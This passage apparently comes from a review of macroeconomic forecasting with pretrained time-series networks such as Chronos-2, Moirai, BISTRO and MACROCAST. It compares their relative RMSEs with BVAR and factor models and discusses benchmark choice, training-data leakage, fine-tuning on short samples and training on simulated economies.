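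The benchmark makes all these gains look larger than they are. A first-order autoregression uses only the latest value, but a rise in unemployment this month makes another rise more likely. Suppose that each monthly change equals half the previous change plus a shock with variance $\sigma^2$. A forecaster who looks only at the latest level can do little better than predict no change, and the variance of the error is then $\sigma^2/(1-0.5^2) = 1.33\,\sigma^2$. Adding a second lag reduces it to $\sigma^2$, so a linear model with one more coefficient has a relative RMSE of $\sqrt{1/1.33} = 0.87$. Goulet Coulombe's quarterly contest used a benchmark with four lags. The relative RMSEs in the studies of BISTRO and MACROCAST, discussed below, are also measured against a one-lag benchmark, so they are not comparable with most of those given earlier.

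Newer networks do better. Chronos-2, which Amazon released in 2025, has about 120 million parameters, learned largely from simulated data, and can draw on related series as well as the target's own past. Across all 120 series, its median relative RMSE was 0.945 one month ahead, 0.937 at three months and 0.979 at twelve, compared with 0.965, 0.970 and 0.999 for the better of the BVAR and the factor model. This lead of 2 or 3% over the linear models is the best result for a pretrained network in the study.

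Carriero and colleagues also built a hybrid, in which a pretrained network forecasts the part of each series that the BVAR did not explain. With Moirai as the network, the median relative RMSE one month ahead was 0.973, compared with 0.983 for the BVAR and 0.999 for Moirai alone. The worst result for any series was 1.14 with the hybrid and 1.44 with Moirai alone. The hybrid brought no improvement at twelve months. Carriero and colleagues attribute the gain to nonlinear patterns that the BVAR misses. However, a model with strong priors also leaves some linear signal unexplained, and the network may have recovered that.

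They attribute the hybrid's success to forecast errors that are "nearly orthogonal" at short horizons. They base this on a correlation of 0.07, across series, between the relative RMSEs of the BVAR and TimesFM. A low correlation means that the two models do well on different series. It does not establish that their errors on the same series are unrelated over time, which is what matters most when combining two forecasts.

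### Outcomes the network may already have seen

A network trained in 2024 may have learned from the outcomes it is later tested on forecasting. This data leakage undermines any test on past data. According to Carriero and colleagues, the training data of Moirai, Lag-Llama and IBM's Tiny Time Mixers include a large part of FRED-MD. Even if a network's training data exclude the target series, they may include other series that collapsed in the same months.

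TimesFM's forecasts of housing starts a year ahead had a relative RMSE of 0.48, against 0.86 for the BVAR and 0.99 for the factor model, because it predicted the housing collapse around 2007 almost perfectly. Carriero and colleagues point out that TimesFM's training data cover those years. The result therefore doesn't prove that a pretrained network can predict a regime change in advance.

To judge how much hindsight helps, they gave the linear models the same advantage by estimating the BVAR and the factor model on all data up to 2022 and then "forecasting" 1985 to 2019 again. Both models now beat the autoregression for the great majority of series and were clearly more accurate than Moirai and TimesFM.

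This shows that hindsight can improve forecasts by more than any of the pretrained networks did, but it probably overstates how much hindsight helped the networks. The BVAR uses all its coefficients to fit these 120 series, whereas the same series would make up about 0.0003% of Moirai's 27 billion training observations. A network also receives no dates, so it can exploit data it has seen only if it recognises a stretch of numbers. The effect of leakage lies somewhere between nothing and the linear models' gain, and the experiment cannot narrow that range.

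Leakage is most troubling for claims about crises, because having seen a crash in training helps most when forecasting that crash. Guerron-Quintana and co-authors (2026) compared Chronos-2 with BVARs of different sizes on FRED-MD data. According to *MACROCAST*'s summary of their results, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its lead was largest in crises, when breaks made the linear models unreliable. One would expect this pattern from a network that has learned to adapt to breaks, but also from one that has seen how those crises ended. Chronos-2's reliance on simulated training data makes leakage less likely, but its developers finished it after all the crises in question.

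Other evidence on crises is less favourable. Carriero and colleagues tested the models separately on 2020 to 2022, leaving out March to June 2020. Every model did worse than before the pandemic and struggled to beat the autoregression. Moirai and Chronos were about as accurate as the BVAR and the factor model, even though the two networks' training data may have included the pandemic. Jetwiriyanon and co-authors (2025) used Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT to forecast New Zealand's GDP without further training. The networks matched or beat conventional models in stable times but became less accurate in the rapid shock of the pandemic. The findings are compatible, since a network can lose accuracy in a crisis and still lose less than a BVAR does.

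### BISTRO: one network for 63 economies

Economic and financial series make up about 0.1% of Moirai's training data. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) suspected this was why it did poorly on their data. They continued its training on 4,925 series from 63 economies and called the result BISTRO. Training the same architecture on the BIS data alone gave weaker results, so these series were enough to adapt a pretrained network but too few to train one from scratch.

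The table shows BISTRO's RMSEs relative to those of a first-order autoregression, the only econometric benchmark in the study. For year-on-year GDP growth, the horizons are one to four quarters.

| Target | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, average of 26 countries | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| Unemployment, United States | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

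| Target | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, average of all countries | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| GDP, United States | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 0.98 |

The gains for unemployment up to six months ahead are far larger than any in the other studies. Without the extra training, Moirai had ratios of 0.97 to 1.08 at the same horizons. The US GDP forecasts are clearly poor. Several features of the study also make its numbers hard to interpret.

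The first concerns the training years. The test periods are 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023 onward. In one place, Koyuncu and colleagues state that the training data for each test period run from 1984 to 2024 without the test years. The network that forecast 1995 would then have been trained on data from 1996 to 2004 and from the 2008 crisis. Elsewhere they describe an expanding sample, which normally includes only data from before the test period. If the first description is right, the test measures how well BISTRO fills gaps in a known history, which is easier than forecasting. The unemployment rates just before and after an omitted test year also reveal a good deal about the months between.

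The averages are also inconsistent. Koyuncu and colleagues label the averages in their table as medians, but these averages equal the means of the country results. For unemployment, the country results imply medians of about 0.78, 0.70, 0.75 and 1.01, while the medians in the text are between 0.72 and 0.90. For GDP, the text's medians of 0.62 to 0.70 at all but the longest horizon do not match the table. BISTRO beats the autoregression at short horizons on all these figures, but a year ahead, the unemployment figures range from a modest gain to a clear loss.

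None of the test periods contains a US recession, so the study offers little evidence about US downturns. Each of the first three periods covers only one year, or four observations of GDP. A BVAR or ridge regression trained on the same 63 economies would have been a more informative benchmark, especially since pooling alone helped linear models so much in Fen and Undavia's work.

Koyuncu and colleagues present the inflation surge of 2021 as an example of a regime change that BISTRO detected. In June 2021, BISTRO projected persistent US inflation, while the autoregression and Moirai projected a quick decline. Koyuncu and colleagues acknowledge that the training data for this example included 2021, but argue that a network that had memorised the series would have reproduced it exactly, which BISTRO did not. This rules out perfect recall, but having learned from the training data that such rises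 continued in 2021 would be enough to produce the same forecasts.

### Fine-tuning on short samples

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained network further on the data one wants to forecast. It seemed to help with BISTRO, but BISTRO's developers had thousands of series. With one country's data, the problem of fitting a large model to a small sample returns.

Carriero and colleagues fine-tuned Moirai and TimesFM on FRED-MD once a year. When they let all of Moirai's weights change, it overfitted severely and forecast badly. When they froze the transformer layers of both networks, leaving about 10 million weights adjustable, the forecasts were similar to or slightly better than those without fine-tuning. Guerron-Quintana and co-authors found that fine-tuning Chronos-2 on a short macroeconomic sample made it less accurate for most variables and horizons. They attribute this to overfitting, saying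 that the network adapted to the quirks of the sample and lost some of the general patterns it had learned in pretraining.

These failures suggest that pretrained networks forecast US data accurately mainly because they have learned patterns common to many kinds of series. A few hundred months of US data contain too little information to improve on those patterns and are noisy enough to distort them.

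### Training on simulated economies

One solution is to generate the training data. *MACROCAST* presents a network of the same name, built by Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, who had earlier compared the existing networks. It has about one million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Chronos-2. They first trained it on roughly ten million artificial series, which included trends, cycles, sudden steps, spikes and processes that switch between two regimes. This stage used no real data, so the network could not have seen any actual outcomes in it.

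They then fine-tuned it separately for each month's data vintage, again mostly on simulated data. For every vintage, they estimated factor models, BVARs and simple autoregressions, and used them to generate artificial samples of 400 months each. They added samples made by cutting the real vintage into blocks of two to eight years and joining the blocks in random order. The network used for forecasts in October 2008 was therefore not trained on later data or revisions. Each vintage yields 2,100 artificial datasets, and the fine-tuning takes nine minutes.

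This removes leakage through the data but not through the researchers, who designed the network in 2026 knowing that steps and regime switches would be useful to train on. They also kept standard data transformations that other economists had chosen after seeing the full sample.

The table gives relative RMSEs for forecasts made from August 1999 to December 2024. Horizons are counted from the month of the vintage. That month's figures are not yet published, so "1 month" is two months after the latest data.

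| Target | Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | BVAR | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Payroll employment | Factor model | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Payroll employment | Chronos-2 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Payroll employment | MACROCAST | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Industrial production | BVAR | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
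| Industrial production | Factor model | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Industrial production | Chronos-2 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Industrial production | MACROCAST | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment rate | BVAR | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Unemployment rate | Factor model | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment rate | Chronos-2 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Unemployment rate | MACROCAST | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

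For payrolls, MACROCAST's RMSE was 7 to 13% lower than that of the better linear model, and its gains over the autoregression were statistically significant at every horizon. This is the strongest result for a neural network on employment in a test without leaked data. For unemployment one month ahead, its RMSE was 18% higher than the BVAR's. For industrial production, it did slightly worse than the linear models at one month and 2 to 4% better at longer horizons, mainly because the linear models did worse than the autoregression at those horizons.

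Across all 123 series, the gains were small but reliable. MACROCAST beat the autoregression for about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon. Its median relative RMSE at one month was 0.971, compared with 0.977 for Chronos-2, 0.979 for the factor model and 0.991 for the BVAR. At twelve months, MACROCAST's median was 0.995.

These gains probably do not come from nonlinearity in the economy. Of the 2,100 artificial datasets per vintage, 1,200 come from linear models, and only the 900 made of reshuffled real data can contain nonlinear patterns specific to the US economy. When a forecaster does not know which of several linear models generated the data, the best forecast is an average of their predictions, weighted by how well each model fits. A network trained on data simulated from these models learns to approximate this average. MACROCAST may therefore be largely an efficient way of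 combining and shrinking linear models.

The pandemic may also explain much of the payroll result. The scoring excludes forecasts for January to June 2020 but includes forecasts for later months that were made during the collapse. In May 2020, the latest payroll figure was April's fall of about 14%. A linear model that carried a tenth of that fall forward to August would have predicted a drop of 1.4%, when employment was recovering. Monthly payroll growth usually varies by one or two tenths of a per cent, so that one error could add as much to the score as years of ordinary errors. A network trained on series with brief spikes could have treated April's fall as another spike.

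The earlier comparison supports this suspicion. From 1985 to 2019, none of TimesFM, Moirai or the linear models beat the autoregression on payrolls by more than 1% at six or twelve months. In the sample that runs to 2024, MACROCAST beats it by 15% and 10% at those horizons, and even Chronos-2, which the researchers did not fine-tune on macroeconomic data, beats it by 7% and 4%. The two tests also differ in their starting dates and data vintages, so the comparison is not conclusive. Separate scores for the years before 2020 would show how much of MACROCAST's lead on payrolls existed before the pandemic.
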